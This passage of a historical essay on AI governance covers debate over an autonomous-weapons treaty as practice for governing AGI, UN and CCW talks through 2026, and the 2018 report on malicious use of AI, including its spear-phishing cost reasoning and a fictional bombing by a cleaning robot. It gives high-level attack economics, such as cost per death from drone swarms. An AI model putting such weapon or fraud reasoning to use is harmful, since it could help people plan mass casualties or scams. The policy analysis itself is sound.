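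This inference depends on states playing a large part in developing AGI. One reader put the chance at 30% or more that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science and engineering or on profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that the weapons work would then be less relevant and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more, but said it made sense to plan for both possibilities because nobody knew which would happen.

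Aguirre had written that a treaty would show states that cooperation serves their interests better than racing. A commenter pointed out that states can know this and race anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by arming whatever the other does. They lack a mechanism that makes cooperation stable. Aguirre agreed that he had put the point badly. A weapons treaty would therefore be most useful as a rehearsal if it included ways to detect and deter cheating, and a declaration of shared principles would be much less useful.

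### Lives saved and lives risked

Two of Aguirre's arguments did not depend on AGI. One was that small antipersonnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction, as Russell had been saying since 2015. Aguirre estimated that if each drone cost $100 and half of them failed, each death would cost $200, which he doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, about as much as a single nuclear warhead, and the drones would cost far less to develop.

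Bogosian probably wrote the longest critical comment under the post, since its writer referred to his own earlier posts on the subject. The critic replied that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres. He added that drones released from one shipping container would need around half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres, even at 20 kilometres an hour, and by then people would have raised the alarm. Most potential victims would also be indoors or in vehicles. Aguirre called this speculative and thought the critic had allowed for better defences but not for better weapons. The critic answered that anyone who imagines better weapons should also imagine better defences.

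Aguirre's other argument compared the number of soldiers machines might save with the number of people a nuclear war would kill. He used estimates of one to seven billion deaths in the first year of a large nuclear war, and a 0.5% to 20% chance of such a war over the next few decades. He then supposed that autonomous weapons would raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. The extra expected deaths range from 500,000 (0.1 × 0.5% × 1 billion) to 140 million (0.1 × 20% × 7 billion). He gave the upper figure as 150 million.

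He also put the argument in terms of a single war. Suppose *N* soldiers would die if people did the fighting, and the war has a chance *p* of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. Using machines saves the *N* soldiers but raises that chance to *q*. Expected deaths change by (*q* − *p*) × *M* − *N*. Aguirre thought *N* would be tens of thousands at most. If *N* is 50,000 and a nuclear exchange would kill a billion people, the machines cause more deaths than they prevent once they add more than one in 20,000 to the chance of a nuclear exchange.

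The critic estimated a larger benefit. About 87,000 people were dying each year in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He also thought Aguirre's range was misleading about the likely harm, and suggested middle values of four billion deaths and a 10% chance of war. The table uses these figures to work out how large a rise in the chance of nuclear war would offset the lives saved. The rises are relative, as in Aguirre's example.

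| Chance of nuclear war and deaths if it happens | Expected deaths before any rise | Extra deaths if the chance rises by a tenth | Rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1 billion | 5 million | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10%, 4 billion | 400 million | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20%, 7 billion | 1.4 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

Using the critic's own middle values, the weapons would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to about 10.02%. Only with his lowest values would a rise of a tenth in that chance kill fewer people than automation saves. The critic accepted that a rise of a tenth would outweigh his figure of 650,000, but thought Aguirre's figure was too pessimistic. He later conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

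However, Aguirre assumed the rise of a tenth rather than deriving it. The same arithmetic would favour autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war slightly less likely. With the middle values, a fall of 0.2% would save 800,000 lives, more than the critic expected automation to save on the battlefield. So the argument depends on whether the weapons make escalation more or less likely.

Aguirre thought autonomous weapons would make unintended escalation more likely because armies want conflicting things from them. Commanders need to know what a weapon will do. But when autonomous weapons fight each other, each side can exploit whatever is predictable about the other's, so designers have a reason to make them flexible and hard to predict, and to make them react faster than people can. Two such forces could turn an incident into a battle before anyone had time to stop them.

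Bogosian had argued the opposite in his earlier post. He reasoned that a clash between machines should be easier to settle, because a government can pay compensation for machines its forces destroy but cannot replace dead soldiers. He also considered the worry that governments would go to war more often if they had fewer soldiers at risk. He cited his own undergraduate paper, which assumed that civilians make up half of war deaths. It found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought the real figure could be above or below that threshold, and added that remotely controlled weapons would have the same effect on a government's willingness to fight.

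Neither side had good evidence about escalation. The critic noted that people had a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology, and Aguirre agreed but saw this as a reason for caution. Caution is reasonable given how many lives are at stake, but it supports a treaty only if the treaty is unlikely to make escalation worse.

### Objections to the rehearsal

The critic agreed that autonomous weapons could provide useful experience for AGI, but thought a ban would prevent people from gaining it. He argued that people worried about AGI mostly want to develop it safely, so they should not practise by prohibiting things. Bogosian had made a related case for using military AI as a test bed. Armies use machines in tense situations, overseen by ethics panels and international watchdogs, and he expected their safety and reliability requirements to be the strictest anywhere. Researchers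 could help write those standards and then apply them to other AI systems. Bogosian disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army, and said it had not affected his views.

Aguirre answered that nobody expected a ban on every autonomous weapon, so armies could still practise on nonlethal systems and on defences against drones. He wanted rival powers to gain experience in agreeing which decisions people may hand over to machines, and then enforcing that agreement. He suggested first prohibiting weapons such as small antipersonnel drones, and negotiating rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control for weapons that remained legal. These rules look much closer than the prohibitions to what safe development of AGI would require. FLI's open letter had asked only for a ban, so the public campaign was a poorer rehearsal for governing AGI than his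 proposal.

The critic also doubted that weapons were the easiest place to start. He thought governments could agree more readily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity, some of which also matter to armed forces. He argued that autonomous weapons might look easy to limit in 2020 but would become harder to limit as they became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that almost nobody was demanding treaties on internet connectivity, and that an agreement there would prove little because so little was at stake. He wanted a case that mattered to armies. This is in tension with his claim that weapons offered an easy win, since the high stakes that make an agreement impressive usually also make it hard to reach.

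Aguirre had also heard the objection that the campaign antagonized the US military and government, and so could reduce AI-risk organizations' influence over other matters. In a footnote, he called this objection "terribly misguided". He thought limits on autonomous weapons would make the United States safer, and that its military planners risked missing this because they heard too little from the people who understood AI best. He also pointed out that the US government and military contain many people with different interests, so a campaign that annoys some officials need not alienate all of them.

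These replies do not settle whether the campaign reduced FLI's influence. A treaty could be good for American security and still irritate the officials who opposed it, and FLI might later need their help on AGI. The cool American and British response to Russell in Geneva suggests that the concern was reasonable. But officials can dislike one proposal and still listen on other subjects, and neither Aguirre nor the people he was answering gave an example of officials refusing to do so.

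Other readers worried about trust more generally. One thought that a burdensome and pointless rule on military AI would use up the goodwill of governments and companies before anyone proposed rules for AGI. Another objected to FLI's viral videos and dramatic language, and feared that groups that used such tactics over weapons would not be believed when they spoke about alignment. Aguirre expected each agreement to make the next one easier by setting precedents and creating enforcement mechanisms. He acknowledged that goodwill might instead run down with use, like a party's political capital when it passes a law.

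Aguirre and the critic also disagreed about tactics. Aguirre thought campaigners had to stigmatize the weapons before governments would agree to limit them. The critic replied that a stigma confined to the United States and other liberal democracies would amount to giving up the weapons unilaterally, and that a government bargains better if its rivals believe it is willing to build them. Aguirre noted that US policy already largely disallowed fully autonomous lethal weapons, yet the country opposed a treaty that would restrain everyone else.

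The reader who had worried about goodwill also argued that FLI should have written a workable proposal before starting a campaign. He doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around autonomy. Someone in an office might satisfy a rule requiring "a human in the loop" by pressing a button to confirm each strike without understanding why the machine selected it. Aguirre replied that the task was hard but worth attempting, and that experts had come up with plenty of good ideas when FLI brought them together. One such meeting had produced a list of possible provisions. But the campaign was years old by then, so the reader seems right that the proposal should have come first, even if public pressure persuaded people to work on the details.

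### The record since 2020

UN votes support Aguirre's claim that the weapons are unpopular. In 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports a 2024 vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The group's count for 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

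The level of support hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. In its 2023 resolution, the UN General Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. In 2025 it asked members of the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate one.

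The major military powers were less cooperative on related questions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that a separate resolution on military AI passed in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the 2025 session, 118 states also voted to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, while nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. These four may have objected more to the text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons than to human control, but anyone hoping to rehearse AGI governance would have wanted their support above all.

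In Geneva, where the CCW works by consensus, progress was slower. A review conference in December 2021 could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported opposition from Russia, the United States and other countries. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. A month later, CCW members gave their expert group until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the group would work up to the deadline without negotiating anything binding.

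A procedural dispute caused further delay. In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Varella (2024) described how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's meeting unless other members restricted observers' participation, so the members met informally instead.

The expert group made progress in 2026. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at its March session, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, called the agreed text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Governments had therefore agreed on a description of the weapons,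 which some of Aguirre's readers had doubted was possible. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots had claimed that states broadly accepted the idea of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, which is close to the structure Aguirre had proposed.

Negotiators weakened the text to reach agreement. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This was probably the most important provision to lose in a rehearsal for governing AGI, because it would have committed governments to having a person review an AI system's judgement before an irreversible action.

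The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, reported that they wanted a treaty within a year. Around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in Business Standard. RBC-Ukraine reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China supported a new protocol or was ready to. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately delaying and said the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

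The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and may recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. A diplomat quoted in Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility". In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by Mint, FLI's Max Tegmark complained that states had decided it was enough to talk about the weapons for a 14th year.

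Six years after Aguirre's post, the treaty meant to set the precedent does not exist. His view that the weapons offered an easy win looks mistaken. The critic's prediction has proved more accurate. In 2026, states were still discussing limits while armies were using increasingly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The leading arms producers were among the most reluctant to accept binding rules. Bogosian had also written that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. That would be a more serious problem for AGI than for small drones, because governments may expect far greater advantages from AGI.

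The failure could still be instructive if the choice of forum caused it. People designing institutions for AGI could avoid a rule that lets one country block 127 others, which is a poor way to reach any agreement. But much of this was clear before the talks began. Aguirre thought a successful treaty would set a strong precedent for AGI. If so, years of refusal by the leading military powers may also set a precedent and make it easier for them to refuse again.

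Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, Business Standard reported. Campaigners achieved treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that way, without needing every government's consent. In 2021, according to Anews, diplomats warned that such a treaty would be of little use if the countries developing autonomous weapons stayed out. It might still protect civilians by making the weapons less acceptable. But Aguirre chose to focus on weapons mainly because a treaty would bring rival military powers into an agreement, so a treaty without them would be much less useful as practice for governing AGI.

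## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

FLI's campaign concerned one harmful use of AI. In February 2018, researchers from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and other institutions described many more, from fraudulent emails to state surveillance, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They asked how governments and researchers could forecast, prevent and limit the harm people might deliberately do with AI.

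### The workshop in Oxford

Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began the project with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. They called the workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", so they had chosen deliberate harm as the subject in advance. CSER announced that the organizers had invited experts in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and law enforcement as well as AI governance and AI safety.

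The list of participants has 36 names. Some had little connection with fears about AGI, such as Ross Anderson, who studied computer security at Cambridge. Paul Scharre and Heather Roff came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Although the subject was malicious use, many of the others were alignment researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike of DeepMind, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the 2015 paper on corrigibility, and Jaan Tallinn also took part.

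On the first day, speakers gave background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that someone should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, to focus the report. A vote on tractability favours measures that could start soon, such as borrowing practices from computer security, over answers to problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

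Brundage, Avin and their co-authors wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, and sent it to all the attendees and to other experts. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Sixteen of them had been at the workshop. More than half of the 26 worked at FHI (seven), CSER (four) or OpenAI (three). FLI, which published Cussins's summary, had partly funded the work with a grant.

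The other authors included Peter Eckersley of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, two employees of the security company Endgame, and scholars of law and political conflict. People with such different interests could probably agree on misuse more easily than on AGI. Even so, they admitted that many disagreements remained.

### Cheaper attacks and new ones

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* begins its argument with the properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can do more of the task by adding computers or copies. It may also do the task better than any person could. An attacker who uses such a system can stay anonymous and far from the victim. Other people can soon reproduce the system because AI researchers tend to publish their methods and code. AI systems also have weaknesses that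 ordinary software lacks.

Nearly all of this helps honest users as well. A program that finds flaws in software is useful both to a company repairing them and to a thief breaking in, and a drone that delivers parcels is similar to one that delivers explosives. AI is therefore dual use, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that researchers could simply avoid producing work that someone might use for harm.

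*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that AI would change the threats people face in three ways, beginning with the expansion of existing threats. Its main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and then writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending the same crude email to a million people, but it takes skilled labour. Suppose a tailored message costs $50 of someone's time and fools one recipient in ten. The fraudster spends $500 for each success, so only fairly rich victims are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost of a message to five cents, each success costs 50 cents and almost anyone is worth attacking. More criminals can also afford to try, and they may not need to speak the victim's language.

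Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already shown that this could work. Their system read people's Twitter posts, wrote each person a message about their interests, and got a high proportion to click on a link. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, probably with a lot of human effort.

AI would also introduce new threats, by doing things that people cannot or giving attackers new targets. Software was becoming able to imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, which few people can do. AI could also steer every drone in a large swarm, which no human team could manage. And as cars came to rely on AI, someone could cause a crash by altering a stop sign so that the car's vision system failed to recognize it, even though a person still would.

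The report lists weaknesses that attackers could exploit, including flaws in the goals designers give to autonomous systems, for which it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This is the closest its main analysis comes to misalignment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated a badly specified goal as a danger in itself, but the report includes it because an attacker could exploit it.

The remaining change was in the typical character of attacks. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that they would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Fraudsters and assassins have usually had to choose between reaching many people and selecting their victims carefully, and AI would make it easier to do both.

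Brundage and colleagues applied this analysis to digital, physical and political security, and found different prospects for defence in each. In digital security, a large company can protect many people at once, as Google does with its spam filter. Physical defences such as nets and lasers cost too much to protect ordinary crowds, but one company, DJI, made about 70% of consumer drones, so governments might reduce the risk somewhat by setting standards for manufacturers. Political security covered propaganda, fake video and surveillance. Nobody had a reliable way to detect fakes. Brundage and colleagues thought it would be even harder to stop authoritarian governments from using AI against their own citizens.

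*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that, over the medium term, the most destructive attacks, such as one on a site holding weapons of mass destruction, would also be the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for protection. Individuals, small firms and poorer states would be more exposed. Without a serious effort to trace and punish attackers, small and medium-sized attacks could become constant and trust could gradually decline. This harm would be serious, but far smaller than the catastrophes that had led Bostrom and Tallinn to worry about AI.

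### The cleaning robot in the ministry

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the threats with short stories. The one about physical security is written as an interim report on an attack at a ministry in Berlin. A "SweepBot" cleaning robot, the same brand as the ministry's own, enters the underground car park late at night. It waits for two of the ministry's robots to pass on their rounds, follows them into a service lift and parks beside them in the utility room.

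On the day of the attack, the robot picks up litter and sweeps corridors with the other cleaning robots. When it detects the finance minister, it stops cleaning and drives towards her. A bomb inside it explodes near her, killing her and wounding some of her staff. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where someone paid in cash. They have no other leads, and shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred of the same model every week.

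Before the explosion, the cleaning robot mostly does what its makers intended, such as finding its way around a building and working alongside other machines. The killers have added a bomb and a way to recognize one person's face. Free software for detecting faces was already easy to find in 2018. AI lets the killers choose a single victim and stay well away from the building. They still need explosives, which many countries control, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" discusses such controls as a defence against armed drones. Cussins thought the story showed why governments might require people to register robots. Investigators might have been able to use a register to find out who bought this one, though a careful buyer could have given a false name.

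*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had used a different cleaning robot, one that knocked over a vase, to explain accidents. Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 report. Policymakers who read about SweepBot learned that a robot could be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wanted. The vase example was just as easy to understand, and it would have shown them that a robot could cause harm its owner did not want.

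### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues limited the report to technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. They considered only cases in which a person or organization uses an AI system, or breaks into one, to undermine someone else's security.

Together, the report's two limits exclude advanced AI escaping human control. The five-year horizon excludes AGI, on most estimates at the time, and the requirement of intent excludes all accidents. The report could still have covered accidents with self-driving cars or medical software if it had only the first limit, or a dictator with an AGI if it had only the second.

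*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described AI safety as a neighbouring field that tries to ensure systems "reliably achieve the goals their designers and users intend". It left that field to others because AI safety deals with unintended harm and the report was about intentional harm. It cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, work by researchers at MIRI, and the research priorities that accompanied FLI's letter of January 2015, so readers who followed these references would soon have found arguments about superintelligence.

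*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also sets aside threats that arise when several parties interact without malice, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or wars that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast. It calls these threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope. These are structural risks, which Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the report, wrote about with Zwetsloot a year later.

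Because the 2018 report leaves out fast-moving wars, it also presents autonomous weapons mainly as tools for assassins, terrorists and repressive governments, or as systems that such people might hack. Aguirre, by contrast, later made accidental escalation central to his case against these weapons.

The workshop had covered a wider range of topics. The organizers' announcement listed the "ownership and regulation of advanced AI systems" among them, and some participants thought the concentration of power in a few organizations was the biggest threat from AI. The report records that opinion in an appendix and explains the decision to focus on direct malicious use and leave out systemic threats, which narrowed the subject again after the workshop.

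Brundage explained the report's focus to Reuters at the time by saying, "There was a gap in the literature around the issue of malicious use." ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences* repeated the remark. The report gives much the same reason, saying that earlier work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. That is a good reason to write one report about misuse, whether or not the authors also had strategic ones. It does less to explain why the same organizations so often chose subjects other than misalignment when they spoke to governments.

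The scope section is clear, but a busy official might never have reached it. The executive summary lists the kinds of attack, the recommendations and the topics for further research, but doesn't mention unintended harm from advanced AI or races between developers.

### Powerful AI in the conclusion

Long-term concerns come up twice in the main text. Early on, the report mentions a survey in which nearly all the AI researchers who replied expected machines to eventually surpass people at every task surveyed. Most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. Dafoe and his co-author Owain Evans had helped conduct the survey. The report describes the consequences as hard to imagine and mostly outside its scope, and says it will return to them briefly.

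"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" discusses highly capable AI in a single paragraph of its conclusion. The paragraph notes that much had already been written about accidents with such AI, and that existing systems fell well short of that level. It then returns to misuse. An intelligent system can serve many different goals, so if powerful systems one day take little expertise to build or run, someone could hack one, or build another, and give it a dangerous goal. The report calls this a "just add your own goals" property, and warns that the damage could be unprecedented, depending on "whose bidding such systems are doing".

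The report's conclusion cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though Bostrom worried that people would try to give a machine a harmless goal and fail. The report instead describes people deliberately giving a machine a harmful goal. Both dangers come from very capable machines, but the second requires someone who intends harm, so it fits a report about misuse.

The passage also assumes that a user could add a goal to a system and get what he wanted. Alignment researchers were trying to make that possible, and most of them thought it was very hard. If they are right, a terrorist who gave a powerful system a dangerous goal might lose control of it as easily as anyone else, and misuse would become an accident. But if alignment research succeeds, who has access to such systems will matter even more. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" does not discuss either possibility.

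Some of the measures in the report's long final appendix would also be relevant to AGI. One is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as its designers specified. Workshop participants were very doubtful that anyone could do this for modern AI. Another difficulty is that people often cannot say in advance exactly how they want a system to behave. This "specification problem" is a large part of misalignment, but the report mentions it only in a parenthesis in a list of research questions.

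"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained AI system without first deleting the original, which could strictly limit the number of dangerous systems. It also raised the idea of tracking the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Such controls would do little against a fraudster with a laptop, and seem better suited to large and powerful systems. Officials who adopted them to fight crime would have had tools that might later help with AGI, whether or not the report was written with that in mind.

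### The recommendations and the question of openness

The first two of the report's four recommendations were meant to break a vicious circle that workshop participants had described. Policymakers who do not understand AI may pass bad laws. Researchers who fear such laws, or fear for their field's reputation and funding, avoid the subject of misuse, so policymakers learn even less. The report therefore recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and avoid hampering research unless the benefits justified it. It also recommended that researchers take dual use seriously when choosing what to work on, and contact the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application.

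The third recommendation was to copy good practice from fields with more experience of dual use. Participants particularly liked "red teaming", in which an organization has its own experts attack its systems to find weak points before an enemy does. The last recommendation was to bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including businesses, ethicists, national security experts and the general public.

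The report's recommendations required no new laws, and hardly anyone could object to them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says it aims to draw attention to areas for further study, without making detailed proposals that might prove unworkable. This was reasonable for 26 people who disagreed about a good deal, but it left governments with little to adopt.

Openness was more controversial. AI researchers published most of their results, often with the code, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether they should sometimes delay publication or withhold part of the work. A group might publish only a rough description of a result, a step-by-step outline, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. The more it publishes, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result.

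Brundage and colleagues suggested several ways to use that range:

- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publication, as people in computer security and biotechnology sometimes do.
- A company could let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the code, which would allow it to set terms, limit how fast anyone could use the system, and cut off abusers.
- A group of trusted organizations could share dangerous results among themselves, perhaps with inspections to check that members kept them secure.

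"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" anticipated most of the obvious objections to withholding research. Openness helps researchers build on each other's work and makes it easier for outsiders to find flaws. A company could use talk of misuse as an excuse to protect its commercial secrets, so the report said that anyone who withheld research should explain why publicly. Governments had tried to control the export of encryption software, which, like AI, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses, and the report suggested that those controls might be an example to avoid. It also said that secrecy probably would not stop a rich and determined attacker, who could steal the code, but would work better against people with less money and skill.

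Providing access through a central company keeps a system away from criminals, but it does so by giving that company more power. Some workshop participants already feared concentrated power more than anything else about AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged this trade-off but did not say how to resolve it. Anyone who fears large technology companies more than criminals would reasonably prefer open publication.

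The press covered this disagreement. E-Commerce Times discussed the recommendation on dual use under the heading "Hampering Innovation". A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, and the debate shifted from whether anyone should withhold research to whether OpenAI had been right to withhold the model.

### Reception

The Centre for the Governance of AI says on its page for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that hundreds of news providers covered the report, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. The page also lists praise from Rory Stewart, then a justice minister in Britain, Mick Ryan, a major general who commanded the Australian Defence College, and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. The centre grew out of FHI's governance program, so it had an interest in presenting the reception favourably. Still,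 a minister, a general and a leading computer scientist are close to the recommendations' intended audience.

In interviews, the authors focused on malicious use. Jack Clark of OpenAI told E-Commerce Times to expect more propaganda and fake news, and Eckersley called for "massive new investments in computer security". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, said in Cussins's article that the report was about how people could do "deliberate harm". The University of Cambridge illustrated its announcement with a BBC clip of a fake Barack Obama. Readers who first learned of OpenAI or CSER through this coverage would have taken them for experts on crime and disinformation.

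Some journalists brought up the more distant future that the authors had left out. Vice reported that 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse "superhuman artificial intelligence". Vice had confused the authors with the meeting's participants. The authors had also considered machines that might outdo people at particular tasks, such as hacking, rather than at everything. ITPro said the report raised concerns about "training computers to be as intelligent as humans". Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gave the report's time frame as five to ten years instead of five. So writing about misuse did not entirely protect the authors from the associations with science fiction that had annoyed Russell.

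Cussins also went beyond the report by suggesting that policymakers might prohibit sales of lethal autonomous weapons, a proposal close to FLI's own campaign. The report, whose authors included Scharre, was more cautious. It described a strong international ban as unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it, and expressed doubt that arms control would stop terrorists.

The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?*, published on 21 February 2018, counted 38 pages on what could go wrong. The report's chapter on what to do about it is about eight pages long, although the appendix adds many more pages of open questions. The imbalance probably helped the report get newspaper coverage, since a scenario about a cleaning robot used in an assassination makes a better story than a research agenda.

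The report's influence on governments is harder to trace. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which also dealt with the misuse of AI. But the malicious-use report had come out only two months earlier, which left little time for it to influence the inquiry, and the committee had its own advice. Rutland noted in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'* that Chris Hankin, a professor at Imperial College London, had advised it on cyber security. The shared interest in misuse is therefore weak evidence that the Lords were following Brundage and his co-authors.

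According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lords: UK Could be World Leader in "Ethical" AI*, one of the committee's five principles was that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This sounds more like a rule against autonomous weapons, or against machines that escape control, than a response to criminals, because a fraudster who asks a program for a hundred fake emails has himself decided to deceive people.

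### The forecasts since 2018

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" gives no probabilities and presents its scenarios as illustrations, some of which might never become technically possible, so its forecasts are difficult to score. Its five-year window ended in February 2023, so evidence from 2025 and 2026 can show whether it identified the right dangers but is less useful for judging its timing.

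"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was right about fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, treats criminal misuse, including cybercrime and impersonation scams, as a present problem. Its researchers study how criminals could use AI to automate their attempts and reach "a wider range of targets", which is almost exactly what the report called the expansion of existing threats. The report also predicted that chatbots would win people's trust in long conversations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the report's five-year forecast period ended, and criminals could then generate fluent messages in languages they didn't know.

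Automated hacking arrived more slowly than some specialists expected. The 2018 report found no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, had expected one within a year. In November 2025 Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and Clark had since helped to found, reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organizations. Anthropic said that the model had done most of the work and that only a few of the attempts had succeeded. This fits the prediction that AI would do skilled work for attackers. But the account comes from the company that sells the model, and attacks that nobody traced to AI may have come much earlier.

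*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had warned that such attacks would be hard to tell from human work or simpler automation, and police still have this problem. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that researchers want a new taskforce in Britain's National Crime Agency to collect data from every police force and log how criminal groups use AI. Without such records, nobody can say how much crime AI has added to what would have happened anyway.

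The warning about fake video hardly counts as a forecast, because "deepfakes", which put one person's face on another's body, began to spread while the authors were still writing. They added a paragraph about pornographic deepfakes on Reddit and the site's attempts to remove them. Their physical scenarios are harder to judge, because the increasingly autonomous weapons in use by 2026 belonged mostly to armies at war, whereas they had been more worried about terrorists and lone killers with adapted consumer robots.

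*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI. Many companies now sell access to their strongest models over the internet but keep the models themselves private, much as the report suggested. Others publish theirs for anyone to download, and the dispute about openness continues. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. Developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could reduce the risks. The 2018 report had asked whether researchers should make such assessments at all, and people were still arguing in 2026 about what the assessments should require.

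## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had raised the question of whether AI researchers should sometimes hold back part of their work. A year later, OpenAI held back part of its work on GPT-2, a language model. Dario Amodei, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had helped write the report, also helped write OpenAI's announcement.

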